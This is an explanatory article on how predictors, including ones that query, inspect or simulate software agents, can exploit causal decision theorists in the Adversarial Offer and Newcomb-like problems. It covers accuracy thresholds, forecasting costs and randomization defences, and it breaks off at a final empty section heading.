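# Exploiting artificial agents that can be predicted, copied or simulated

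## What is an adversarial offer, and what counts as a predictor?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an act would bring about and treats facts already settled as unaffected by the choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the act reveals about those facts, so it picks the act that would be the best news. The two rules agree in most everyday choices, but they can recommend different acts when someone has forecast the choice and already acted on the forecast. A seller with a good forecast can earn money from the difference. Such forecasts are more practical when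 the agent is software, because another party can sometimes read its code, question it at will or run a copy of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both, and the agent knows all this.

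Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. An EDT agent takes one box, because it expects $900,000 from that choice (a 90% chance of the million) and $101,000 from taking both (a 10% chance of the million, plus $1,000). A CDT agent takes both, because it reasons that the million is either in the box or not, and that in both cases taking the second box adds $1,000. The two agents would disagree even if the predictor were much less accurate, since Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

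People who take one box tend to leave richer, as advocates of EDT have argued for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can add that an agent who takes both boxes loses nothing, since it arrives with no money, leaves with $1,000, and would have refused to pay more than $1,000 to play.

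### The offer and its two calculations

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, the Adversarial Offer, in which the causal reasoner does pay. Two boxes, B1 and B2, are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 holds money, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. In three out of four purchases, she has correctly predicted which box the buyer chooses. Both parties know the rules and believe that figure. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin or other random device whose result the seller could not predict.

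The seller's sum is short. She collects $1 per sale and gives away $3 in the quarter of sales where her forecast was wrong:

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

An EDT buyer estimates a box's value given that he buys it. In that case, the chance that the box is full is one in four, so it is worth $0.75 to him. He declines because it costs $1.

The CDT buyer uses a different probability. The seller filled the boxes yesterday and nothing the buyer does now can change them, so he estimates how likely each box is to be full without assuming that he buys it. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, and let p0 be his probability that she predicted no purchase. B1 is full if she predicted B2 or nothing, which has probability p0 + p2. Likewise, B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Because p0, p1 and p2 sum to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least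 one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, at least $0.50 above its price, and buys it.

The result does not depend on any particular opinion about the seller, as a few sample beliefs show:

| What the buyer believes the seller predicted | Chance B1 is full | Chance B2 is full | Value of the better purchase, less the $1 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly B1 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 |
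| B1 with 70%, B2 with 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | $1.10 |
| B1 or B2, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.50 |
| B1, B2 or nothing, equally likely | 0.67 | 0.67 | $1.00 |
| Certainly nothing | 1 | 1 | $2.00 |

The even split in the third row is the most pessimistic view he can take, and he still expects a profit of fifty cents.

The buyer is optimistic only until he has paid. Once he knows which box he holds, he agrees with the seller that it is empty with probability 0.75, and he wishes he had bought the other one. Philosophers call this decision instability. An older example is a man who hears that Death will look for him at midnight in the city where Death expects to find him. Whether he stays in Damascus or goes to Aleppo, his choice is a sign that he should have chosen the other city.

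Instability gives defenders of CDT a partial reply. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the argument has the buyer rely on beliefs he held before deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must have the highest expected value at the moment of choice, and by then a buyer about to take B1 has good reason to think B1 is empty. No purchase passes this test, and neither does declining, since a buyer who is sure he will decline should conclude that both boxes are full. The buyer stays undecided, and he profits if the seller cannot predict how his indecision ends. If she can, Schwarz finds no stable choice left, though he thinks it intuitively better to buy nothing.

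Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against orthodox CDT and grant that a modified version could escape. For example, a buyer could hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by whichever gives it the lowest expected payoff. He would decline the offer, yet still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the offer works against someone who buys a box when he expects it to be worth more than a dollar, but it doesn't prove that every causal reasoner must lose.

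### Why a voluntary loss matters

The predictor in Newcomb's problem gives money away, so nobody is likely to run the game, and a person who thinks that taking one box is right can still comfortably follow CDT. In the Adversarial Offer the predictor makes money, so anyone who can predict a CDT buyer well enough has a reason to set it up. The seller's own decision theory doesn't matter, since she earns the same quarter-dollar whether she follows CDT or EDT. She also doesn't need to know more than the buyer about what is in the boxes, because an outside predictor could fill them and hand them to her closed.

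The buyer's freedom to decline also weakens the objection that the problem rewards irrationality. Any decision theory does badly in a world that pays people for following a rival theory, so a lower payoff alone proves little. But this buyer could keep his money by saying no, and he still pays a dollar for a box. In a two-day version, the loss is certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, and the causal buyer accepts because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average.

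CDT is not the only rule open to exploitation. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better on average than the other, and he describes a choice spread over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a more vivid example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An artificial agent that trades shares sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the agent's source code finds out whether the scandal is real. She demands $100 million from the agent in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. Her message explains this rule.

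An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. On these figures, an agent that always pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses about $0.6 million, the average cost of the rare scandal. In the same report's companion case for CDT, the researcher makes her threat, to release a destructive computer virus, only if she is quite sure the agent will pay to stop it, and the CDT agent pays. She profits in both cases because she can predict what the agent will do.

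### Four levels of access

These calculations don't depend on how the predictor makes its forecast. Early discussions often made the predictor a mysterious being, and Neal quotes philosophers who dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction for that reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) allow much more ordinary predictors, which may rely on a mental model of the agent, notes or a computer simulation. For artificial agents, it is useful to distinguish predictors by what they have access to. A predictor may have only a record of the agent's past behaviour, or it may be able to question the agent. It may have the agent's code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds. Or it may run an exact copy of the agent on the same inputs that the agent will receive.

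Auditors use a similar scale of black-, grey- and white-box access, but they do not all define grey-box access the same way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as a partial view of the system's inner workings, such as the activations of individual neurons or the probabilities from which the system samples its output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as access to the logs, prompts and records of actions that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model. A seller could use either kind of access, since activations may show where a decision is heading and prompts show the agent's instructions.

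A predictor that has only records of past behaviour has to rely on statistics. Neal argues that philosophy graduate students surely differ from the general public in most habits, including how many boxes they take, so a predictor with records of earlier participants could beat chance by sorting newcomers into groups. Records of one individual also work. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that forecasts people's moves from earlier play and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. But such records are a poor guide to how an agent will respond to an unfamiliar offer, or how it will behave after its owner has changed it. Predictions based on them also fail if the buyer knows the records. Neal criticises a published story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she studies philosophy. She knows what philosophy students usually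 choose, so she can work out what the oracle predicted. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer in her position would know which box was full.

A seller can rehearse an offer by questioning an artificial agent, which she can seldom do with a human customer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, contrasts a firm's human hiring practices with AI systems, which an auditor can easily query over and over. A seller could present the same offer a hundred times and count the answers. If the program stores nothing between runs, it won't remember the rehearsals when she makes the real offer. She learns how the agent responds to the inputs she tries and, where the answers vary, how often it gives each one. The real occasion can still differ from every rehearsal if the agent has private instructions from its owner or remembers earlier dealings.

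An agent's code or weights can in principle tell a predictor more than its past behaviour, because together with the inputs and any random draws they determine what the agent does, even in situations nobody has tested. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with monitoring and reputation systems, which show what an agent has already done. But having the code is not the same as having a forecast. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that a program given another program's source code still has to work out how the other will behave, whereas a simulation shows the behaviour directly. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know their agent intimately and predict it correctly 90% of the time, which is already enough to put the agent in a Newcomb-like situation.

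A seller who has an exact copy of the buyer can predict its choice by running the copy, with no need for interpretation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another, for instance because the other is an AI agent whose source code she knows. If the agent is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output, the copy makes the same choice as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators given the same sum. The seller's predictions are then always correct, so every box the buyer takes is empty and the seller keeps the whole dollar. This depends on the inputs being identical, including the wording of the offer, the agent's instructions, its memory and any random numbers it uses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable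 Randomisation* (2024) deals with agents whose source of randomness the simulator cannot predict. A copy of such an agent shows at most how likely each choice is.

For human beings, this last level remains a thought experiment. Neal argues that predicting a person almost perfectly would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps any possible technology. He adds that the simulation would also change the problem. If it is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, a participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice does cause the predictor to fill or empty the box. Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends taking one box in that version of Newcomb's problem. A software buyer could reason the same way about the Adversarial Offer. If it thought it might be the seller's copy, and cared what the original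 earned, it would have a causal reason to consider how its choice fills the boxes.

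## How accurate must the predictor be?

With a $3 prize, the seller must predict the buyer's choice correctly in more than two-thirds of sales. A smaller prize lowers this threshold, and if she can choose the prize, any accuracy better than a coin toss is enough. To see why, keep the price of a box at $1 and let X be the prize. Accuracy, q, is the share of purchases in which she correctly predicted which box the buyer would choose.

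### The threshold with two boxes

A CDT buyer is least willing to buy when he thinks the seller is equally likely to have forecast B1 or B2. Each box is then worth X/2 to him, so if X is above $2, he buys a box no matter what he believes about her forecast.

The seller gives away X in the share 1 − q of sales where her forecast was wrong, so her average profit is

1 − (1 − q)X,

and this is positive if X is below 1/(1 − q). A prize that satisfies both conditions exists whenever 1/(1 − q) is greater than 2, which means whenever q is greater than 1/2.

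Suppose the seller predicts correctly 60% of the time. Any prize between $2 and $2.50 will then work. At $2.25, a buyer who gives each box an even chance of holding the prize expects to gain $2.25/2 − $1 = $0.125, and the seller earns $1 − 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.10 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the same range in a different notation. They add that if the buyer takes one of the two boxes, a seller who guesses at random will be right half the time, so she only needs to do better than that.

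As the prize X falls towards $2, the seller's average profit per sale rises towards 2q − 1 dollars, which is 20 cents at 60% accuracy and 2 cents at 51%. The best prize is therefore just over $2 whatever her accuracy is, so she doesn't have to know q precisely. If she thinks she is right 70% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time, she loses an average of 20 cents per sale with a $3 prize but still makes 10 cents with a $2.25 prize.

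A buyer who is 70% sure that the seller forecast B1 is easier to sell to, because he will pay a dollar for B2 at any prize above $1.43. At $1.60 he expects to gain 12 cents, and a seller who had chosen her forecast by tossing a coin would still earn 20 cents on average. But she would then profit because he is wrong about her, and she would have to know what he believes to set the prize.

### More than two boxes

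The required accuracy falls if the seller offers more boxes. Suppose the buyer may take one of n boxes, and the seller again puts X in every box she predicted he would not buy. At most one box is empty, so the probabilities he assigns to each box being empty add up to at most 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/n or less of being empty. That box is worth at least X(n − 1)/n to him, and he buys if X is above n/(n − 1).

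The seller's profit is still 1 − (1 − q)X. If she sets X as low as the buyer will accept, her profit approaches

1 − (1 − q) × n/(n − 1) = (nq − 1)/(n − 1).

The seller can make a profit if her accuracy q is above 1/n, where n is the number of boxes. With ten boxes, a seller who is right 30% of the time can earn up to 2/9 of the price, or about 22 cents per dollar, slightly more than she could earn with two boxes and 60% accuracy. If a box costs $1, the prize must be between $1.11 and $1.43 for both buyer and seller to expect a gain. At $1.25, a buyer who thinks all ten predictions are equally likely expects to gain 12.5 cents, and the seller earns 12.5 cents on average.

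The formula measures how far the seller has got from guessing to perfect prediction. Guessing among n boxes gives an accuracy of 1/n, so with ten boxes a seller who is right 30% of the time has covered 20 of the 90 percentage points between 10% and 100%. Adding boxes doesn't help her by itself, since a buyer's choice among ten boxes is usually harder to predict than his choice between two. She also has to put up more money, with $11.25 spread across nine boxes to sell one for a dollar, although she gets back whatever the buyer leaves.

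The rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost gives a rough idea of how accurately people can be predicted when they are trying to outguess their opponent. If a third of the rounds were ties, it won about 41% of all rounds. To win a round, it has to forecast the player's move correctly, which random guessing would do 33% of the time. The same accuracy in a three-box offer would be worth up to 12 cents per dollar. This is probably a generous estimate, because people with money at stake might play more carefully.

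### Prediction costs and high stakes

So far the forecasts have been free. Suppose that each one costs the seller k dollars and that a box costs S dollars, with the prize scaled up in proportion. With two boxes she can earn up to (2q − 1)S per sale before costs, so she makes money only if (2q − 1)S is greater than k. Her break-even accuracy is

q = 1/2 + k/(2S).

The cost of a forecast doesn't have to rise with the price of the box. A seller can use the same program to predict a $10 purchase or a $1,000 purchase. As the price rises, the second term shrinks and less accurate predictions become profitable. The table shows this for a forecast that costs $5.

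| Price of a box | Break-even accuracy | Most the seller can earn per sale at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | −$4 |
| $10 | 75% | −$3 |
| $25 | 60% | $0 |
| $100 | 52.5% | $15 |
| $1,000 | 50.25% | $195 |

If the seller offers n boxes at a price of S each and a forecast costs k, the seller breaks even when the predictor's accuracy is 1/n + k(n − 1)/(nS). With ten boxes at $100 each and a $5 forecast, that is 14.5%.

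The seller also pays for forecasts about people who decline to buy. If only one person in ten buys, the forecasting cost per sale is ten times k, and the break-even accuracy in the $100 row rises from 52.5% to 75%. She would therefore benefit from finding out in advance which customers reason causally.

High stakes are risky for a seller whose predictions are barely better than chance. At 51% accuracy and a prize of about twice the price S, she gains S in 51% of sales and loses about S in the rest. She earns 2% of the price per sale on average, but she would need about 10,000 sales before her expected total profit was twice its standard deviation. At 60% accuracy, she would need about 100. Few sellers can make thousands of very large sales to buyers they can predict, so a tiny edge is more useful to someone who makes many moderate offers.

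The buyer may also become cautious. The calculation assumes that he cares only about his average winnings, but most people would not stake half of their wealth on an even chance of slightly more than doubling the stake. Suppose he has logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling his wealth would help him as much as halving it would hurt him. If the box costs a tenth of his wealth, he wants a prize of at least 2.11 times the price, and the seller needs an accuracy above 52.6%. If it costs half of his wealth, he wants at least three times the price, and she needs more than 66.7%. An artificial agent that handles many small transactions for a large company may fit the original assumption better than a person does.

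### Comparison with Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the accuracy above which CDT and EDT disagree is also close to one half. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general formula. The theories disagree if the agent thinks the predictor's accuracy is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the small sum divided by the large one. Accuracy here is the average of the predictor's accuracy when the agent takes the small sum and its accuracy when he leaves it. The threshold is 50.05% with the usual sums, and Neal notes that it is 55% if the large sum is only ten times the small one.

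The formula has the same form as the seller's break-even accuracy, with the ratio of the two sums in place of k/S. In both cases, a slight edge on a much larger amount has to make up for a small sure amount, either the $1,000 or the cost of the forecast.

Because the threshold is low, Lewis concludes that a predictor could simulate the agent with a very imperfect replica, and that even another person in the same position might be good enough. Similarly, a seller of boxes could run an earlier version of the buyer's program, provided that the two versions chose the same box more than half the time.

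Nozick presumed that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem were right only 60% of the time, everyone would take both boxes, and he considered it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Neal, who also favours taking both boxes, thinks many people would still take one. Their disagreement about people's intuitions matters less for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller earns ten cents per sale on average even at 60% accuracy. An EDT buyer declines the offer if (1 − q)X is less than $1, and if forecasts are free, the seller profits on average under the same condition. CDT and EDT therefore start to disagree about the offer at the same accuracy at which the seller starts to profit from a CDT buyer.

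### Which accuracy counts

A predictor's overall success rate can be misleading, because only mistakes about actual purchases cost the seller money. Suppose she studies 100 people and correctly predicts that 90 of them will decline. The other ten each buy a box, and she predicts the right box for five of them. She is right about 95 of the 100 people, but her accuracy among buyers, q, is one half, and she earns nothing.

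In the Adversarial Offer, the seller also needs to know more than which decision theory a customer follows. If she knows that he follows CDT, she knows that he will buy, so she can avoid making forecasts about people who would decline, but she doesn't know which box he will take. In Newcomb's problem, knowing the agent's decision theory is enough for the predictor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that which agents end up richer there depends on Δ, the amount by which following CDT rather than EDT raises the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. EDT agents end up richer if Δ is greater than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, and CDT agents end up richer if it is smaller. A predictor who went only by people's home towns might be fairly accurate across a population, but Δ would be zero, because a person who changed his decision theory would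 still come from the same town.

She might try to learn that by watching how people choose between two boxes when nothing depends on it. Suppose 70% take the left one, so she always forecasts left and puts a $2.50 prize in the right one. If her customers behave like the people she watched, she earns an average of 25 cents per sale. But a customer who knows her rule will take the right-hand box, and she loses $1.50. If one customer in seven knows her rule, her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the break-even point for a $2.50 prize.

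A causal buyer is especially likely to switch in this way, since he picks whichever box he thinks she is less likely to have predicted. Anything he learns about her method can change his choice. Her accuracy on people who had no reason to avoid the expected box will therefore tend to overstate her accuracy in a real sale. To do well, she has to predict which box he will choose when he tries to outguess her.

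Neal raises a similar difficulty for Newcomb's problem. People often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act, so a predictor would have to collect data from people who believed that the choice was real. Their behaviour may also depend on how accurate they think the predictor is. In his example, people who are told that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that limits it to 65%, people who are told 65% might limit it to 60%, and so on down to 50%. He considers this unlikely, but calls it an empirical question.

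Predictors can also look more accurate than they are if tested on the data used to build them. In an experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed, but they found afterwards that a simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have been right about 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. They had chosen the rule to fit those 40 people, so Neal thinks its true accuracy was probably lower.

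A predictor's success depends on its opponent. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine to play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a match is like the seller, and the other is like a buyer with two boxes. The machines looked for patterns in recent play and usually beat their human opponents. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's, which was simpler, won by about 55 to 45.

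Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software and had them play ten games against each other. Shannon's machine won an average of 55.8 of the first 100 rounds. It was behind in three of the ten games after 50 rounds but ahead in all of them after 100. A two-box seller with 55.8% accuracy could earn up to about 12 cents per dollar. If she used Hagelbarger's machine to predict a customer who chose with Shannon's, she would be right 44.2% of the time and lose about 12 cents or more per dollar, even though the same predictor had done well against people. Shannon's machine in turn lost to a newer program that searched its past play for longer patterns and won 57.3 rounds out of 100.

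Finally, a seller who predicts well enough to profit on average may still lose money on one of the boxes. Suppose she is right 90% of the time about people who buy B1 and 50% of the time about people who buy B2, and that half of her customers choose each. With a prize of $2.25, she earns an average of 32.5 cents per sale overall but loses an average of 12.5 cents per sale of B2. If customers find this out, they will all buy B2, including followers of EDT who would otherwise have declined.

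She can prevent this by making her forecasts equally accurate for both choices, though that may make them less accurate overall. Neal works out an example for Newcomb's problem with two groups of people. A predictor who always forecasts the more common choice in each group is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers, or 87% of people overall. By sometimes deliberately forecasting the less common choice, the predictor can be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, but no more than 77% accurate.

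### Must a causal buyer be completely unpredictable?

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a CDT agent must be completely unpredictable to avoid losing money in this kind of offer, because a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can set a profitable prize. This is correct under the assumptions of their example. In practice a forecast usually costs money, so the buyer is safe if the seller's accuracy is no higher than 1/2 + k/(2S), where k is the cost of the forecast and S is the price of the box. The same accuracy may therefore be too low to exploit him on a $10 box but high enough on a $10,000 one.

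His position is also worse because the seller designs the offer and can look for the version in which he is easiest to predict. She can change the number of boxes, their order, their labels or the wording. If he tends to take the first box on a list when he has no other reason to choose, she only needs to find that out once. He would have to be unpredictable in every version she might try.

Schwarz's undecided buyer gains 12.5 cents per purchase on average with a prize of $2.25, provided that the seller cannot predict which box he will end up choosing and so is right only half the time. If she is right 60% of the time, he should expect to lose 10 cents. Each box considered separately still looks as if it would gain him 12.5 cents, so indecision is no longer stable by the test that Schwarz applies to a related three-box puzzle. Indecision fails this test at any accuracy above one half. Schwarz's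 reply therefore protects the buyer only if the seller cannot predict at all how he will resolve his indecision.

A buyer may have a better defence if he doubts that the seller fills the boxes as promised. The CDT calculation relies on his knowing that at least one box contains money. He has a reason to doubt it, since a dishonest seller could leave both boxes empty and keep the whole dollar every time. Let d be the probability he gives to this. The better box is then sure to be worth only (1 − d)X/2 to him, so to be certain of a sale the seller must offer a prize above 2/(1 − d). If she is in fact honest, she can afford this only if

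q > (1 + d)/2.

A buyer who thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud is safe from an honest seller who predicts him with 60% accuracy, even if he is willing to buy at the right price. To be safe from a seller with 95% accuracy, he would need to think fraud at least 90% likely.

Doubting that the seller has filled either box is different from suspecting that she predicts well. A causal buyer who is convinced of her skill still buys, and he declines only if he believes that both boxes may be empty. An honest seller can reduce this doubt by having a third party fill the boxes, or by opening both after each sale to show that at least one was full.

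The seller can also raise the prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a similar adjustment for a variant in which she sometimes leaves every box empty. If her predictions are perfect, she never has to pay the prize, so she can promise as much as she can afford to put in a box. A buyer who is 99% sure of fraud would still pay a dollar for a box if the prize were $201 and he thought each forecast equally likely. However, he may find a $201 prize harder to believe in than a $3 one. Suppose d is his probability of fraud, and his trust, 1 − d, falls fast enough as the prize X rises that (1 − d)X never exceeds $2. If he still thinks each forecast equally likely, he never expects a profit and declines at any prize.

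## Does flipping a coin protect the agent?

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money because the seller can predict which box he will take. He could try to prevent this by letting a coin decide, but the original rules give him no random device whose result she cannot predict. Suppose now that he has a fair coin and that she cannot predict how it will land, although she may still be able to predict that he will flip it.

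### What the coin is worth

The buyer takes B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If the seller forecast B1, the $3 is in B2, and he buys B2 half the time. His average result is

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

His average gain is the same if she forecast B2. If she forecast no purchase, both boxes are full and he gains $2. So he gains at least 50 cents on average whatever she forecast, while a buyer whose choice she predicts correctly 75% of the time loses 25 cents on average.

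The seller cannot solve this by choosing a smaller prize. If she forecast a purchase, a buyer who flips the coin gains X/2 − 1 dollars on average with a prize of X, which is a profit whenever X is above $2. But X must be above $2 for her to be sure of selling to a causal buyer. Likewise, with n boxes, any prize that is certain to attract a causal buyer also gives an average profit to a buyer who rolls a fair n-sided die.

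The coin has to be close to fair to protect the agent. Neal gives an example for Newcomb's problem in which half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time, even though everyone is randomizing. In the Adversarial Offer with a $3 prize, a buyer who takes B1 with probability greater than two-thirds loses money on average if the seller knows that probability.

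An EDT buyer who has a fair coin will use it to choose a box, because a box he chooses himself is probably empty, while a box the coin chooses is worth $1.50 to him. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) calculates that EDT also recommends a coin toss to the man who is trying to avoid Death, using a coin that Death cannot predict.

### Why a causal buyer may not use it

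To a causal buyer, a coin flip is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that the seller forecast B1. After the price, he values B2 at $1.10, B1 at −$0.10 and the coin at $0.50, so he buys B2. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers the coin. He is willing to flip it only if the two boxes look equally good to him, and even then he can break the tie another way without violating CDT. For example, he could take the first box in alphabetical order whenever he is indifferent, and the seller could predict him once she knew this habit.

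She can also remove the tie by always putting an extra cent in B1. A buyer who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely then prefers B1. If he is sure that she forecast a purchase, he is indifferent only if he thinks there is about a 50.17% chance that she forecast B1, and orthodox CDT gives him no reason to hold exactly that belief.

Some causal decision theorists are ratificationists, who apply much the same test as Schwarz. An option passes only if it still looks best to the agent once he knows he will choose it. Without a coin, no option in the offer passes. With a coin, the only option that passes is taking each box half the time. This version of CDT also makes the buyer indifferent again when one box has an extra cent in it. A ratificationist with an unpredictable coin therefore makes money from the original offer.

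Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller can change the offer to penalize the buyer for using a coin. The coin may be unpredictable, but the buyer's decision to use it should be as easy to predict as any other decision.

### Sellers who punish randomization

A seller can leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. If the prize is $3 and she identifies a share s of the buyers who flip coins, she earns an average of 1 − 1.5(1 − s) dollars from each of them, so she makes a profit as long as s is above one-third.

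However, a causal buyer may now refuse to buy, because he no longer knows that at least one box is full. Let r be the probability he gives to her having predicted a coin flip. If he thinks the other two forecasts, B1 and B2, are equally likely, each box is worth 1.5(1 − r) dollars to him, and he declines if r is above one-third. At r = 1/2, each box is worth 75 cents. Declining is no more stable here than in the original offer, and no option passes the ratificationist's test. But an orthodox causal buyer who acts on his initial probabilities keeps his money if r is above one-third.

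The seller can overcome the buyer's suspicion by raising the prize, as she can with a buyer who suspects fraud. At r = 1/2, she needs a prize above $4. To profit at that prize, she must correctly predict more than 75% of the choices of buyers who don't flip coins and catch more than half of the buyers who do.

Exploiting the buyer is easier if the seller can watch him. She can fill the boxes as usual but empty them if she sees him toss a coin. CDT takes this into account because flipping the coin causes the boxes to be empty. If she is sure to notice, flipping the coin and buying is worth −$1 to him, so he never does it. By the original argument, CDT still recommends buying a box without the coin, and he then loses 25 cents on average.

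The seller can deter the buyer from flipping a coin even if she notices only one toss in ten. If he thinks both forecasts equally likely, he values the coin flip at $0.35 and either box at $0.50, so he buys a box without flipping. An EDT buyer facing the same seller flips the coin and gains $0.35 on average. If the seller instead forecasts whether the buyer will flip, her forecast is already settled when he decides. The possibility that she forecast a flip therefore lowers the value of every purchase, with or without the coin, while the possibility of being seen lowers only the value of flipping.

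The idea of penalizing randomization is as old as Newcomb's problem. Neal notes that Nozick specified in an endnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Spencer and Wells's 2019 case *The Frustrator*, which closely resembles the Adversarial Offer, also has a predictor that is very good at detecting mixed strategies and punishes them severely. Neal considers Nozick's rule unmotivated and compares it to emptying the box if a participant uses logarithms while thinking. The comparison seems unfair to the seller, because how often a buyer takes each box is part of his behaviour, and she has an obvious financial reason to care about that but not about logarithms.

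### A seller who runs four simulations

A seller who can simulate the buyer can penalize randomization without checking whether the buyer randomizes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a seller who runs four independent simulations of the buyer and sees only their choices. If all four buy the same box, she puts $3 in the other one. If all four decline, she puts $3 in a box chosen at random. If their choices differ, she leaves both boxes empty.

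Suppose the buyer flips a fair coin, and so does each simulation. All four buy B1 with probability 1/16, and all four buy B2 with probability 1/16, so there is money in one of the boxes only one time in eight. He then has an even chance of choosing the right one. His average result is

1/8 × 1/2 × $3 − $1 = 3/16 − 1 ≈ −$0.81.

An unfair coin hardly helps. If the agent always buys a box, he does best by taking one of them about 79% of the time, but he still loses 75 cents on average, compared with a whole dollar if he always takes the same box.

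She doesn't need all four simulations to beat a fair coin. Applying the same rule with fewer of them gives these results:

| Number of simulations | Chance that they all agree | Average result for a buyer who flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +$0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | −$0.25 |
| 3 | 25% | −$0.63 |
| 4 | 12.5% | −$0.81 |

With two simulations the coin-flipper loses as much as a buyer without a coin lost in the original offer.

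These are the results if he buys, but a causal buyer might not. If he knows he will flip a fair coin, he knows the simulations will probably disagree. Each box then holds $3 with probability 1/16 and is worth about 19 cents to him, so he prefers to decline. But if he is certain to decline, all four simulations decline too, and each box is worth $1.50.

He can settle between the two by buying in about 9.6% of offers and flipping the coin to choose the box. All four simulations then decline about two-thirds of the time, and each box holds $3 with probability 1/3, which makes it worth its price. He has no reason to change his mind, and he breaks even on average. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the most profitable policy is to buy about 4.6% of the time, which earns him roughly one cent per offer.

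The four-simulation seller makes no money from a causal buyer who knows his own probabilities and takes them into account. Given those probabilities, his coin flips are independent of the simulated ones, so the chance that a box is full is the same whether he buys it or not. His causal estimate of its value is therefore correct, whereas in the original offer it was too high. She makes money from a causal buyer who doesn't randomize, such as the one who breaks ties alphabetically, because all four simulations take the same box as he does and that box is always empty. She also profits from a buyer who randomizes but wrongly believes that the simulations probably agreed.

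All this depends on the simulated coins being independent of the real one. Cooper and colleagues also consider a seller who runs one simulation whose random choices always match the buyer's. The best policy is to buy nothing, because the buyer would always choose the empty box. A causal buyer still prefers to buy, for the same reason as in the original offer. Whether a seller can match a program's random choices depends on how the program generates them.

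*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which develops a theory of how agents with limited computing power should learn to choose, argues against relying on coins being easy to find. A common standard in learning theory is that a learner's average regret, the amount by which it falls short of a good alternative, should shrink to zero over time. But for any given agent, there is a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer in which its regret must stay high. The usual way around such cases is to let the agent randomize independently. The paper objects that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face, and that it would be odd for a theory of learning to depend on situations without a coin being rare at present.

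### Paying for the coin

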